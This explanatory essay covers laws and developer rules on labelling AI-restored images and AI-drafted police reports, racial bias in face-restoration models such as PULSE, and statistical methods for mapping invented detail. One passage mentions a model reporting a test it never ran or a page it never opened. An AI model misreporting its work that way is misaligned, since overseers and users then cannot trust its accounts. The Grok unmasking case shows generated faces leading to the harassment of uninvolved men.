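China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since September 1, 2025, also use two kinds of mark, implicit labels in a file's metadata and explicit labels that users can see or hear. The measures build on 2022 rules for "deep synthesis", which those rules define to include image enhancement and restoration as well as image generation. The measures have no general exemption for assistive editing, but they require explicit labels only from services that could confuse the public, including those that generate faces or significantly change the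 features that identify a person. Users can ask for a copy without the explicit label, but the provider must then make them responsible for labelling and keep a record.

India's amended IT rules, which the government notified in February 2026, require services that offer tools for making synthetic material to label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata. The rules define this material as audio or visual content that a computer has created or altered so that it appears real and depicts a person or event in a way people would likely take for real. The definition excludes routine or good-faith editing, such as enhancement, noise reduction and colour adjustment, provided the edit does not materially alter or misrepresent the substance, context or meaning of the original. An earlier draft would have made the label cover a tenth of the picture, but the government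 dropped that requirement.

India's exemption is the clearest about restoration. It names enhancement but limits the exemption by the effect of the edit, so a company can't rely on the name of the technique alone. The Commission's guidelines include the same idea in their general test, but their entry for sharpening refers to its purpose, which is clarity. A program meant to make a picture clearer can still change who appears in it.

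California's AI Transparency Act applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users, so it does not cover a small restoration app. A 2025 amendment moved its start from January to August 2, 2026. Large providers must put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio, naming the company, the system and the time, and must give users the option of a visible one. The visible option covers content that the system "created or altered", but the clause on hidden disclosures refers to AI-generated content that the system created. A provider could argue that a sharpened photograph is altered, not created, and so needs no hidden disclosure. However, the same clause requires the time of "creation or alteration", which suggests that alterations count too. The act has no exemption for routine edits, and it does not cover text.

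### One blurred photograph under each law

A photograph of a distant person can be so blurred that several different faces would fit it. If its owner runs it through a popular AI tool, the tool can produce a sharp portrait with invented eyes, mouth and jaw.

Under the EU rules, the tool's provider could argue that the edit is exempt as "sharpening for enhanced clarity", and a regulator could argue that it is a "substantial facial modification", which is not exempt. The regulator has the better case because the exemption depends on preserving the picture's meaning, and an edit that might make a portrait show someone else changes the most important thing the portrait conveys. The provider should therefore mark the image. A newspaper that publishes it as a photograph of the original subject should also add a visible label.

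| | Mark readable by software | Label visible to people | Must it show the affected part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, on the better reading | Yes, if a professional presents it as real | No |
| China | Very likely | Yes, if the service significantly changes identifying features | No |
| India | Yes, if the new face materially alters the original, where feasible | Yes, on the same condition | No |
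| California | Probably, though the wording is disputable | Only if the user chooses it | No |

A label saying that AI was used would satisfy all of these laws. A viewer could then know that AI modified the portrait and still believe that the software had only cleaned up a face the camera captured.

The conditions in the table also create a practical difficulty. Suppose the owner uses the same tool to restore a second photograph, which has a sharp face and a dusty background. The EU guidelines allow a provider to mark the first output and not the second. But the tool has no picture of the true face to compare with its own, so it can't check directly whether it changed the person's identity. It would have to estimate how much the faces that could fit the source differ from one another. A provider that doesn't want to build this can comply with the law by marking every output, but then removed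 dust gets the same mark as an invented jaw.

### Police reports

Two American states have passed laws for the narrower case of software that drafts police reports, often from body-camera audio. Utah's 2025 law, SB 180, requires a disclaimer on any report written wholly or partly by generative AI. The report's author must also certify having checked it for accuracy.

California's SB 524, in force since January 1, 2026, requires any police report written fully or partly by AI to state that. The officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report. It must also keep a record of who used the software and which recordings the draft came from. Utah's law has no comparable requirement to keep the draft.

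The draft matters because the final report combines material from the recording, the software and the officer. Suppose the audio records an officer shouting "show me your hands", and the draft adds that the suspect reached for a waistband. If the officer leaves that sentence in and signs the report, it becomes the officer's own claim. An officer who saw the movement can support the claim from memory, although the recording doesn't establish it. Without the draft, nobody could tell later whether the officer had brought up the waistband or accepted the software's suggestion.

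Keeping the draft doesn't mark what the software inferred, though. Comparing the draft with the final report shows what the officer changed, but someone still has to compare the draft with the recording to find the inferences. California's law at least ensures that the agency has a record of where to look, and none of the general marking laws requires such a record for a restored photograph. Neither state's law covers the photograph in the example above, because both deal only with written reports.

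### What developers ask of their models

Developers also write rules for how their models should behave. These rules could in principle cover what the laws miss, because a model can mark the parts of its summary that go beyond the document.

The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which contains the company's rules for its models, told models to express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. This resembles the second of the four questions above, whether a plausible alternative would change someone's decision. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026, so the earlier wording indicates the company's approach but may not be its current rule.

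Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks for calibrated confidence and rules out creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. It also lists being honest "about what you did and didn't do" among the standards of a good professional. A model breaks this standard if it reports running a test it never ran or reading a page it never opened.

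It is less clear how either text applies to filled-in content. Rules about uncertainty don't cover an addition that the model is rightly sure of, such as "France" in the summary of the letter that mentions the Eiffel Tower. A calibrated model would not flag it, which is fine for most readers but hides the addition from anyone who needs to know what the letter's author actually wrote.

Rules against deception leave a different gap because they mainly concern what a model is trying to do. A model that adds a motive when summarizing the committee minutes may not internally represent the motive as an addition. Asking it to report honestly what it did helps only if it can distinguish the sentences that came from the document from those it added.

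These texts are hardest to apply to images. Anthropic's constitution applies its honesty norms to sincere assertions, and a sharpened portrait isn't obviously an assertion. A model that returns the portrait with the words "here is the restored photo" has arguably implied that it recovered the face from the source, but if it returns only the file, there is no statement to judge. A developer who wants the model to disclose an invented face would do better to write a specific instruction, such as to name any facial feature that was unclear in the source, than to rely on a general duty of honesty.

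## Checking restored faces for bias

When a photograph is too blurred to show a person's features, the restoration model's prior largely determines the sharpened face. If the model learned mainly from photographs of white people, it will make most of its mistakes on photographs of other people. The best-known case is PULSE, a face upscaler that researchers at Duke University released in 2020.

### How PULSE makes a face

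*PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that takes a face of 16 by 16 pixels and returns one of 1024 by 1024, which is 4,096 output pixels for each source pixel. The method searches for a new face that would match the source if shrunk, rather than sharpening the source.

The candidates come from StyleGAN, a face generator that Nvidia trained on 70,000 photographs from Flickr. StyleGAN turns a list of numbers, z, into a realistic face, G(z). The search has four steps:

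1. Pick a random z and generate the face G(z).
2. Shrink that face to 16 by 16 pixels and measure how far it is from the source.
3. Adjust z in the direction that reduces the difference, and repeat. A hundred rounds take about five seconds.
4. Return the face if the remaining difference is below a small threshold. Otherwise, report failure.

The measure in the second step is the downscaling loss:

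L(z) = ‖DS(G(z)) − y‖ₚᵖ

Here y is the source and DS is the shrinking operation. The double bars mean to raise the difference at each pixel to a power p and add up the results. Throughout the search, PULSE keeps z in the region where StyleGAN's random numbers normally fall, because numbers outside it can produce pictures that aren't faces.

Every face in the feasible set shrinks to the source, so a loss of zero doesn't identify anyone. For example, a pale face in shadow and a darker face in bright light can shrink to nearly the same pixel values. Menon and colleagues show visibly different faces that all shrink to one source. Starting the search from a different random z usually produces a different face. They warn in their documentation that PULSE "makes imaginary faces of people who do not exist" and is unsuitable for identification.

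The faces still look convincing. In a test that enlarged the images less, 40 people rated pictures from 1 to 5, and PULSE's faces averaged 3.60, compared with 3.74 for the real photographs.

### The Obama image

In June 2020 the programmer Denis Malimonov shared Face Depixelizer, an easy-to-run version of PULSE, and someone tried it on a pixelated picture of Barack Obama. The Register's *Once again, racial biases show up in AI image databases* (2020) describes the result as having white skin, blue eyes and brown hair. The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020) reports that pictures of the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also came out looking white. Robert Osazuwa Ness, a machine learning researcher, ran the code independently and got a similar result from a self-portrait.

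Ness told Vice that the Obama example was striking because people could still recognise Obama in the blurred version. They could see that the software had got his face wrong, an error nobody would have noticed in a stranger's photograph.

Menon and colleagues agreed that PULSE produced white faces much more often than others, and added a section on bias to their paper. They told The Register that they had missed the problem because they had tested PULSE on a collection of celebrity photographs, about 90 percent of which were of white people. When Menon, who is Indian, later tried a personal photograph, PULSE often produced a white face. Separately, the first public code returned a face even when the search had failed to find one that fit the source. Some of the faces people posted may therefore not have matched even the 256 pixels they started from.

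### Data, generator or search

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, blamed the training data and predicted that if the same system were trained on a dataset from Senegal, "everyone will look African" (Clark, 2020). Timnit Gebru, an expert on algorithmic bias, objected that the harms of machine learning can't be reduced to biased datasets. According to The Gradient, LeCun replied that his remark concerned only this case. The artist Mario Klingemann instead blamed the search. When he started it from various random places in the same generator, he got more non-white faces from the pixelated Obama, although Clark cautions that his set-up differed slightly from PULSE.

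Menon and colleagues tested several explanations. Changing the size of the search region made no apparent difference. Neither did adding random starts, which conflicts with Klingemann's result. They also checked whether PULSE more often failed to find a fitting face for people of colour. It found one for 79 percent of Black faces, 83 percent of white faces and 90 percent of Latino faces, so this wasn't the main cause either. The remaining explanation was StyleGAN, whose faces another research team had found to be about 73 percent white, 10 percent Black and 3 percent Indian.

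In *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) compared two search methods using the same data and generator. They trained the generator on 80 percent dogs and 20 percent cats, then shrank pictures of 500 dogs and 125 cats to 8 by 8 pixels. PULSE restored 101 of the cats as dogs but only 10 of the dogs as cats. Posterior sampling, which draws images according to the model's probabilities, got 70 cats and 59 dogs wrong. The search method therefore caused much of the imbalance, although PULSE made slightly fewer errors in total.

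In *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024) trained five methods on a collection with seven racial groups of similar size, and again on a subset that was more than 80 percent white. They then used a classifier to check whether each restored face had kept its original race. The table gives the error rates for three of the methods.

| Method | Trained on mostly white faces | Trained on balanced faces |
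|---|---|---|
| DDRM, a diffusion method | 68% | 36% |
| PULSE | 65% | 59% |
| Posterior sampling | 33% | 31% |

Balanced data helped DDRM a great deal but PULSE only a little. Even with it, none of the five methods passed a statistical test for equal treatment of the groups. The classifier makes mistakes, so the exact rates are less reliable than the large differences.

Laszkiewicz and colleagues also averaged many faces and shrank the result to 4 by 4 pixels, which left no usable information about race. From these tiny images, the PULSE model trained on balanced data produced almost only faces that the classifier labelled Southeast Asian or Latino, and none that it labelled white. LeCun was right that different data produces different faces, but the results were still unbalanced because the search can settle on a few groups even when the training data is balanced.

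### A source that cannot separate two groups

A group that is a majority in the prior can make up nearly all of the output. Suppose 1,000 people, 900 from group A and 100 from group B, have photographs too blurred to show which group they belong to. A correct prior gives each person a 90 percent probability of belonging to A.

Software that always chooses the likelier group will draw all 1,000 faces as members of A. It is right about the group for all 900 members of A and none of the 100 members of B, or 90 percent of people overall. Posterior sampling draws a member of A nine times in ten, whoever is in the photograph. It is right for 810 members of A and 10 members of B, or 82 percent overall. The software could also choose the group by tossing a coin.

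| Rule | Right for group A | Right for group B | Right overall | Share of output faces from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the likelier group | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Posterior sampling | 90% | 10% | 82% | 10% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Weak evidence in the photograph doesn't change the first rule's behaviour. If a photograph has features that are twice as common in B as in A, the probability of A is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 2), or about 82 percent, so the software still draws a face from A. The evidence would have to favour B by more than nine to one before the software restored anyone in B as a member of B. Jalal and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why a method that maximizes accuracy makes an existing imbalance worse.

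Posterior sampling spreads the errors more evenly, but each user still receives one sharp face. Under all three rules, the viewer gets no notice that the source did not show the group.

### Four definitions of fair restoration

Most definitions of fairness concern decisions such as loans, where the result should not depend on a person's group. Restoration is different because the output should show the same group as the person in the source. Jalal and colleagues therefore propose new definitions. In their notation, x is the true picture, x̂ is the restored one, y is the source, and cᵢ is a group:

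- Representation demographic parity: Pr(x̂ ∈ cᵢ | x ∈ cᵢ) is the same for every group. Everyone has the same chance of coming out as a member of their own group.
- Proportional representation: Pr(x̂ ∈ cᵢ) = Pr(x ∈ cᵢ). Each group is as common in the output as among the people photographed.
- Conditional proportional representation: Pr(x̂ ∈ cᵢ | y) = Pr(x ∈ cᵢ | y). The proportions are also right among all the people who could have produced a particular source.
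- Symmetric pairwise error: Pr(x̂ ∈ cᵢ, x ∈ cⱼ) = Pr(x̂ ∈ cⱼ, x ∈ cᵢ). As many members of A come out as B as the reverse.

Posterior sampling satisfies all of these except the first. In the example, 90 members of A come out as B and 90 members of B come out as A, so the output still has 900 faces from A and 100 from B. But members of A have a 90 percent chance of coming out as A, while members of B have only a 10 percent chance of coming out as B. The coin toss gives both groups the same chance of coming out as their own group, but it makes half the output faces B when only a tenth of the people are.

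No method can avoid this conflict unless it makes no errors. To keep the totals at 900 and 100, the number of A members who come out as B must equal the number of B members who come out as A. But equal error rates would require nine errors in A for each error in B. Jalal and colleagues prove that the same conflict arises whenever one group is a majority and the source can't perfectly distinguish it from the others.

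Representation demographic parity also depends on how an auditor draws the groups. Suppose the software is equally likely to restore white, East Asian and South Asian faces as members of their own group, but sometimes confuses the two Asian groups. If the auditor merges those two groups, confusions between them no longer count as errors. Asian faces then have a higher success rate than white faces, and the software fails the test it had passed. Posterior sampling doesn't need a list of groups, and it is the only method that satisfies the conditional definition for every possible grouping.

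That is a strong argument for sampling, but it has limits. Jalal and colleagues acknowledge that members of a minority still have a higher error rate, and that none of the definitions covers the quality of the faces. The guarantee also assumes that the prior matches the people who use the software. If a model learned that 3 percent of faces are Indian, faithful sampling will still fail most users in India when the source image is badly blurred.

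Jalal and colleagues count randomness as an advantage, since people who dislike a result can rerun the software until it represents them. This works for someone restoring a self-portrait, but a person who doesn't know the face can't tell when to stop, and may stop at a face they expected.

### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Recent audits mostly cover tasks close to restoration, such as compression and portrait editing. *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?* (2025) notes that restoration may affect demographic groups differently, and that the question still needs a dedicated study.

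*Gone With the Bits* (Qiu, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) tested nine neural compression models, which store a face in very little data and then rebuild it. At the lowest setting that people judged, a face of 64 by 64 pixels was stored in about 80 bits, as much as ten typed letters. African faces came out lighter, and people's accuracy in labelling the faces' original skin type fell by 32 percent. Standard measures of image quality were nearly the same for every racial group, so a developer who relied on them would have missed the problem.

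The same audit shows that automatic checks can themselves be biased. Blurring real photographs made a classifier label many dark-skinned faces as lighter, so part of the measured bias came from the classifier, though human judgments confirmed that some of it was real. Training on racially balanced data reduced the bias with one dataset but not another, perhaps because skin tones within each racial group were still uneven.

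*Personalized Face Super-Resolution with Identity Decoupling and Fitting* (2025) reports that when faces were enlarged 16 times, many existing methods kept the person's identity in fewer than half of cases, according to an automatic face checker. The paper's own method, which also uses reference photographs of the same person, preserved race in 96 percent of cases. It was notably worse at preserving expressions because it relies more on the reference photographs than on the blurred source, so a restored photograph might show the right person with a smile that wasn't in the original.

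Commercial chatbots can also fill in the hidden part of a face. Cooper and Farid (2026), in *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification*, removed the lower half of 400 faces, split evenly between women and men and among four racial groups. ChatGPT and Gemini completed all of them, and Grok completed 80. A face recognition system then compared each completed face with the original, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Pairs of real photographs averaged 0.71 when they showed the same person and 0.04 when they showed different people. ChatGPT's completed faces averaged 0.34, Gemini's 0.52 and Grok's 0.51.

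These scores may overstate the tools' accuracy, since each completed face had the same pose and lighting as the original. Cooper and Farid therefore ran a second test with 91 US senators photographed in real masks, and compared the restored faces with the senators' official portraits. The average score was 0.41 for ChatGPT and 0.38 for Gemini. With a threshold that wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 100, 6 to 8 percent of the restored faces failed to match the right senator, but a search among a million strangers would return about 10,000 false matches. With a threshold of one in a million, 45 to 52 percent failed.

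Both ChatGPT and Gemini did worse on women than on men. The racial differences varied by tool. ChatGPT scored higher on South Asian faces than on the others, while Gemini scored slightly lower on East Asian faces. Cooper and Farid leave the cause open because the upper half of a face might reveal less about the rest in some groups. Whatever the cause, an audit of one tool is a poor guide to another. Scores also vary between runs of the same tool, ranging from 0.29 to 0.54 when ChatGPT unmasked the same senator 100 times.

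Two audits of portrait editing show a related problem. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) found that skin was lighter in 62 to 71 percent of edited portraits, and that changes in apparent race mostly affected people who weren't white. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) found that skin tone had little effect on whether most models made the requested edit. But the models made more unrequested changes to men's faces, especially those of dark-skinned men. An audit that checks only whether the software did what the user asked would miss these changes. A restoration audit should also check whether the software changed features that were already clear in the source.

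### The "unmasked" agent in Minneapolis

On January 7, 2026, an Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. (The shooting of Alex Pretti was a separate event.) The agent wore a mask in the bystander videos, so people on X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to remove it, and Grok produced a face. Tuquero (2026) reports in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* that other versions also circulated, including one in which the man was smiling.

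People online soon named the man as Steve Grove. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) said it was not immediately clear where the name came from, while Cooper and Farid attribute it to a reverse image search with the generated face. People targeted at least two uninvolved men, the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune* and Steven Grove, who owns a gun shop in Missouri and had never been to Minnesota. The gun shop owner woke to find people attacking his Facebook page, and Meta then removed his personal account and rejected his appeal. News organizations identified the agent as someone else.

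A fairer model would not have prevented this. Even a posterior sampler with a perfect prior would have drawn a stranger's face under the mask, and the crowd might just have gone after a different person.

A practical check is to generate several faces that fit the source before returning any. If they differ in features that people use to recognise someone, the tool should show several together or decline. A handful of random draws isn't enough, because with the 90-to-10 prior, ten draws would all come from the majority about 35 percent of the time, making the result look more certain than it is. The developer should also search deliberately for different faces that fit, and use more general methods to locate uncertain pixels.

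Showing several possible faces helps someone who is restoring a relative's portrait and can recognise the right one. If the photograph shows a masked stranger in the news, the tool should decline to generate any faces and explain that the photograph doesn't show what is under the mask. Anyone could crop out one of the faces and post it, and each extra face might lead strangers to pursue another person.

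## Finding the inferred parts of an image

To mark the inferred parts of an image, software first needs a map of how much the output could have varied at each pixel or region while still fitting the source. Nobody can make this map from the finished image alone, because an invented edge and a recorded edge can have identical pixel values. The extra information can come from more runs of the model, examples with known answers, or a formula for how the source lost its detail.

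With the formula, a simple map of the inferred parts can be made by subtraction. Suppose the source records the average of each block of four pixels, and a restored block has the values 0, 0, 200 and 200. The average of 100 is observed. Subtracting it from each value leaves −100, −100, 100 and 100, which is the part the model supplied (the null-space component). But this map treats all fine detail alike, whether the source leaves one plausible arrangement or hundreds. It is also blank wherever the output is flat, so a restored block of four 100s leaves only zeros, even if the software has smoothed away the stroke of a letter. A better map must compare the output with other pictures that would fit the source.

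### Running the model several times

A generative restoration model can return a different picture each time it processes the same source, and repeated sampling turns those differences into a map. It needs only the source and a model that someone can run more than once:

1. Restore the source several times, with a different random seed for each run.
2. At each pixel, calculate the standard deviation of the results, which measures how far they typically lie from their average.
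3. Display these numbers as an image that is bright where the runs disagreed.

If five runs give a pixel the values 90, 100, 100, 100 and 110, the standard deviation is about 6. If they give 20, 20, 180, 180 and 180, it is about 78, perhaps because the runs put an edge in different places.

Vuong and colleagues tried this with FixAnything, their video clean-up model. Over five runs, sky and ground varied little, while buildings, which the model could complete in many plausible ways, varied a lot. They then compared the outputs with the real footage. The quarter of pixels with the least spread scored 25.7 decibels on average, and the quarter with the most spread scored 14.4.

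Decibels here measure the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

MSE is the mean squared difference between the output and the true image, and 255 is the highest pixel value. A higher PSNR means a closer match, and each 10 dB increase means a tenfold drop in squared error. The 11.3 dB gap therefore means the squared error was about 13 times as large where the runs disagreed most. The typical error was roughly 49 grey levels there and 13 where they agreed.

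So the spread does pick out many of the bad pixels. Vuong and colleagues call the analysis preliminary, and an average over a quarter of the pixels can't show how many serious errors lie among the ones that looked safe. (They also use "hallucination" for anything the model has to invent because the input views don't show it, whether or not it is false.)

One run of the method on a 61-frame clip took 309 seconds on a high-end chip, so five runs would take about 26 minutes. Cutting the denoising steps from 50 to 5 reduced a run to 31 seconds with comparable quality. A small number of runs can miss rare alternatives, as with the faces drawn from a 90-to-10 prior.

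Running a model more times doesn't help when it is consistently wrong, because the spread measures how much the outputs differ from one another, which may have little to do with how far they are from the truth. The model trained on photographs of sky, for example, restores an ambiguous block as flat grey 99 times in 100. If the block really contained an edge, five runs would still give five flat blocks about 95 percent of the time, and the map would show no spread where the output is wrong.

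Iagaru and colleagues produced an error of this kind by training a network to enlarge blurred handwritten digits without including any 1s, 3s or 4s in the training set. The network turned a 4 into a 9. Because it always gave the same output for the same input, the team varied the input by shrinking the 9 back down and adding noise to it in 50 different ways. The network returned a 9 each time.

Even when spread is high, the outputs may all be wrong, so a user who sees several versions shouldn't assume that one of them is right. When the same team drew 11 outputs from a diffusion model for satellite images, the outputs could show different details, none of which matched the true scene.

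### Setting bounds from known answers

Conformal prediction deals with consistent errors by comparing the model with the truth. It needs a set of sharp images that the model did not see in training, called calibration images. With 99 of them and an acceptable error rate of 10 percent, the procedure for one pixel position is:

1. Degrade each of the 99 images in the way that the real sources are degraded.
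2. Restore each one and record how far the restored pixel is from the true value.
3. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th.
4. In a new image, extend an interval by that amount on either side of the restored value.

If the 90th smallest error is 24 grey levels and the restored pixel in the new image has a value of 100, the interval runs from 76 to 124.

The bound is the 90th smallest calibration error because, if the new image comes from the same population as the other 99, its unknown error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a combined ranking. In 90 of those places it is no larger than the bound, so the interval contains the true value with a probability of at least 90 percent. In general, with n calibration images and an error rate α, the bound is the k-th smallest error, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up to a whole number. This holds however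 the model works, so a bad model also gets valid intervals, but they are wide.

Sky is easier to restore than lettering, so giving every pixel the same interval width makes the intervals needlessly wide in the sky. The developer can instead start with a rough prediction of the error at each pixel and use the calibration images to find a factor that makes the predictions large enough. If the rough prediction is 4 grey levels in the sky and 20 along an edge, a factor of 1.5 gives intervals of ±6 and ±30. The spread from repeated sampling can serve as the rough prediction. But a spread of zero stays zero whatever the factor, so the developer also has to set a minimum width. Otherwise, a pixel that the model gets wrong in the same way every time would have an interval of zero width.

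The method's main weakness is that the 90 percent is an average over images. Suppose that 90 percent of the people in a set of portraits belong to group A and 10 percent to group B. Intervals that contain the truth for 95 percent of group A and only 45 percent of group B reach exactly 90 percent overall. Coverage can also vary between regions of an image. If sky fills four fifths of the pixels and the intervals there never fail, they can fail for half of the remaining pixels, possibly the ones that show faces. The guarantee holds in both cases. Even if coverage is uniform, a 12-megapixel photograph will have 1.2 million pixels outside their intervals on average.

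In *Super-Resolution of Solar Magnetograms via Adaptive Stratified Ensemble Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Norouzi Kandalan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) upscale maps of the Sun's magnetic field from an older satellite to the resolution of a newer one. Both satellites were observing in 2010 and 2011, so the team could pair 1,569 images from the older satellite with real higher-resolution images from the newer one. The main predictor of error was the complexity of the image. Quiet parts of the Sun are nearly featureless, while active regions have strong fields that change sharply over short distances. A single error bound for all images could be right on average but too wide for the quiet Sun and too narrow for the active regions, which matter most to anyone studying solar flares.

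The team trained three specialist networks, for images of low, medium and high complexity. A developer can divide conformal bounds in the same way, calibrating each group separately on its own images. With eight or nine calibration images, a 90 percent bound is set at the ninth smallest error, so eight images are too few and nine make the bound the largest error. Separate bounds give guarantees only for the groups that the developer thought to separate, and those guarantees don't carry over to a different kind of source, such as from daylight portraits to night-time security footage.

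A viewer can't read millions of intervals, so a confidence mask simplifies them by dividing the image into regions to rely on and regions to doubt. *Looks Too Good To Be True* (Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues, 2024) describes masks of this kind, which highlight uncertain regions of a restored image with a statistical guarantee. One way to build a mask for generative upscaling is to rank the pixels by predicted error, then use calibration images to find how many pixels the mask must cover to keep the average error in the rest below a chosen limit.

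A limit on the average error can allow small but serious mistakes. If a digit on a sign fills a thousandth of the picture and every pixel in it is wrong by 200 grey levels, the digit adds only 0.2 to the average error. A mask with a limit of 10 could leave it uncovered. For lettering and faces, the developer should calibrate the mask on the error within those regions.

### Scoring patterns instead of pixels

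Pixel errors are also a poor measure of invention, because a faint error across the whole picture can produce the same total error as a small object that was never there. *CHEM* (Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues, 2025) therefore applies conformal prediction to wavelets, which are small patterns that each have a size, direction and position. Its method, the Conformal Hallucination Estimation Metric, splits each image into these patterns and calculates a conformal bound for the strength of each one. A pattern scores zero if its true strength is within the bound. Otherwise, its score is its distance outside the bound, up to a cap, which the paper treats as a sign of hallucination.

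Calculating the score requires the true image, so CHEM can't flag an invented detail in a new photograph. It can show where a model tends to invent things on test images and help a developer choose between models.

Measuring hallucination with CHEM changes which models look good. In a test on blurred galaxy images, a network with about 22,000 adjustable values had a squared error similar to that of one with 7.8 million, but a much better CHEM score. As the larger network trained, its training error kept falling while its hallucination score began to rise. On everyday photographs enlarged four times, a diffusion method did well on average squared error but had some of the worst outliers on CHEM, so a developer who looked only at squared error might have picked it.

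Li and colleagues also compared three kinds of map on a single galaxy image. A map of pixel intervals with a conformal-style guarantee flagged the equivalent of 98 percent of the image, which makes it hardly more useful than a general notice. A map of errors in the null-space component flagged 46 percent, and the CHEM map flagged about 2 percent. The team had adapted the pixel-interval method by training a small extra network to predict the errors, so the original might do better.

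The maps often located problems in different places. When each flagged its worst 1 percent of pixels, the best-matching version of CHEM shared about 23 percent of them with the interval map and about 10 percent with the null-space map. The overlap expected by chance is 1 percent, so the maps are detecting something in common, but a user who switched from one to another would see most of the warnings appear in different places.

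### Looking for other scenes that fit

Sampling and calibration describe a particular model. Iagaru and colleagues instead ask how much any model could learn from the source. They measure the source's feasible set by its diameter, the distance between the two most different scenes in it.

Consider again a block of two black pixels (0) and two light ones (200) that appears in the source only as an average of 100. One possible block is light on top and dark below, and another is the reverse. They differ by 200 at every pixel. Flat grey is wrong by 100 whichever is true. A sharp output that matches one of them is perfect if the guess is right and wrong by 200 if it isn't. No output can guarantee an error below 100, which is half the diameter. If an output is realistic and fits the source, it belongs to the feasible set itself, so its error can't be larger than the full diameter either:

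½ diameter ≤ worst-case error ≤ diameter

The team also works out when false detail must occur. A model whose output is consistent with its source image can only invent details that would barely have changed that image. If noise can shift each source pixel by up to 2 grey levels, such a detail can change a pixel by at most 4, because the scenes with and without the detail could produce the same pixel value if noise raised one by 2 and lowered the other by 2.

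If a model's outputs are realistic and fit the source, and for one source they all lie closer together than half the diameter, then the model will get at least one possible scene wrong by adding or removing a detail. That detail can be any size up to half the diameter. The same is true of a model whose outputs hardly change when the noise in the source changes. Adding noise during training, a common way to make a model more stable, therefore does not protect against these errors.

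This explains the failure of the sky model, whose outputs agreed closely even though the source allowed very different scenes. Where the spread is small and the diameter is large, the model keeps choosing the same answer without support from the source. The theorem shows that the model fails on at least one scene. It doesn't show how often such scenes occur. The theorem applies to every kind of model, so the only remedies are to record more of the scene or to rule out some scenes as unrealistic.

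Estimating the diameter requires the degradation formula and a large collection of sharp images, but no restoration model:

1. Apply the formula to every image in the collection.
2. Keep the images whose degraded versions match the source to within the noise.
3. Find the two that differ most and measure the distance between them.
4. Show this pair to someone who can judge whether the difference matters.

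The search can underestimate the diameter because it finds only alternatives that are in the collection. A small diameter may therefore mean only that the collection lacks the right picture. If the collection holds only realistic scenes, the search never overestimates the diameter, so a large one proves that the region is uncertain.

The satellite collection held only 179 pairs, and two whole images were very unlikely to match the same low-resolution image. The team cut them into more than 160,000 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and many of these did match. The team then reassembled the patches into a map of the whole scene, with the two most different versions of each part side by side. One result had farmland in the middle of a forest, which is unlikely but consistent with the low-resolution image. When the team tested an upscaler on these patches, many of its errors were close to half the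 diameter, which is the distance between the two most different versions. That suggests the upscaler was returning something near the middle of the possibilities instead of a sharp guess.

The search found no pairs among more than 16,500 brain scan slices, because no two were similar enough to share the same measurements. The team instead made pairs by replacing the ventricle, a fluid-filled space in the middle of the brain, with one from another scan in a way that barely changed the measurements. They tested a reconstruction network on the 1,686 pairs that passed their quality checks. The network's worst errors were usually larger than the half-diameter bound but of the same order of magnitude. Some exceeded the full diameter, because a set of two images leaves out most of the scans that would fit the measurements.

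A person can test a single important detail by hand. A radiologist who wonders whether the software missed a cyst can take a cyst from another scan, remove the part that the measurements would have recorded, and blend the rest into the reconstruction. If the result looks like a real scan with a cyst, the measurements can't rule the cyst out. If removing that part ruins the cyst's appearance, the measurements would have revealed it. This method could add or delete blood vessels, but it visibly changed a mass because the measurements had recorded much of it. The test works only when the measurements follow a known, linear formula, such as averaging, and it covers only the details that someone thinks to try.

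### Bounds from smoothness alone

A developer without a collection of similar images can make an assumption about the scene instead. *Single Image Inpainting and Super-Resolution with Simultaneous Uncertainty Guarantees* (Horváth and Csáji, 2025) treats brightness as a smooth surface over the picture and limits how rough that surface can be. The method rules out a value for a missing pixel if even the smoothest surface through that value and all the observed pixels is too rough. The remaining values form the interval. The method finds the interval's two ends by solving a quadratic equation rather than testing values one by one.

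If the true scene stays within the roughness limit, the intervals contain the true value of every missing pixel at once. This is a much stronger guarantee than intervals that are correct 90 percent of the time on average at each pixel. One way to choose the limit is to measure the roughness of 1,000 images of the same kind, such as X-rays, and take a value that at least 950 of them don't exceed.

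The method assumes that the observed pixels are free of noise and that the whole scene belongs to the chosen class of smooth surfaces. A thin pen stroke hidden under a scratch could break the second assumption. The interval would then be narrow and centred on the colour of the paper, so it would exclude the colour of the ink, and nothing in the visible pixels would reveal the error.

### Realistic output and the factor of two

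Better generators won't remove the need for these maps. Cohen and colleagues prove that the minimum uncertainty rises as restorations become more realistic, and at least doubles when realism is perfect.

Both terms have a precise meaning here. Output is perfectly realistic if, for any given source, it varies in the same way as the true scenes that could have produced that source. Exact posterior sampling has this property. Cohen and colleagues measure uncertainty by the entropy power of the error:

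N = e^(2h/d) / (2πe)

Here h is the entropy of the error given the source, which measures how unpredictable the error is, and d is the number of values in the image. For a single value that follows a bell curve, N is the variance. The inherent uncertainty is the same quantity calculated for the true scene, given the source. By the theorem, the lowest achievable uncertainty is at least the inherent uncertainty multiplied by a factor that rises from 1 when realism isn't required to 2 when the output must be perfectly realistic.

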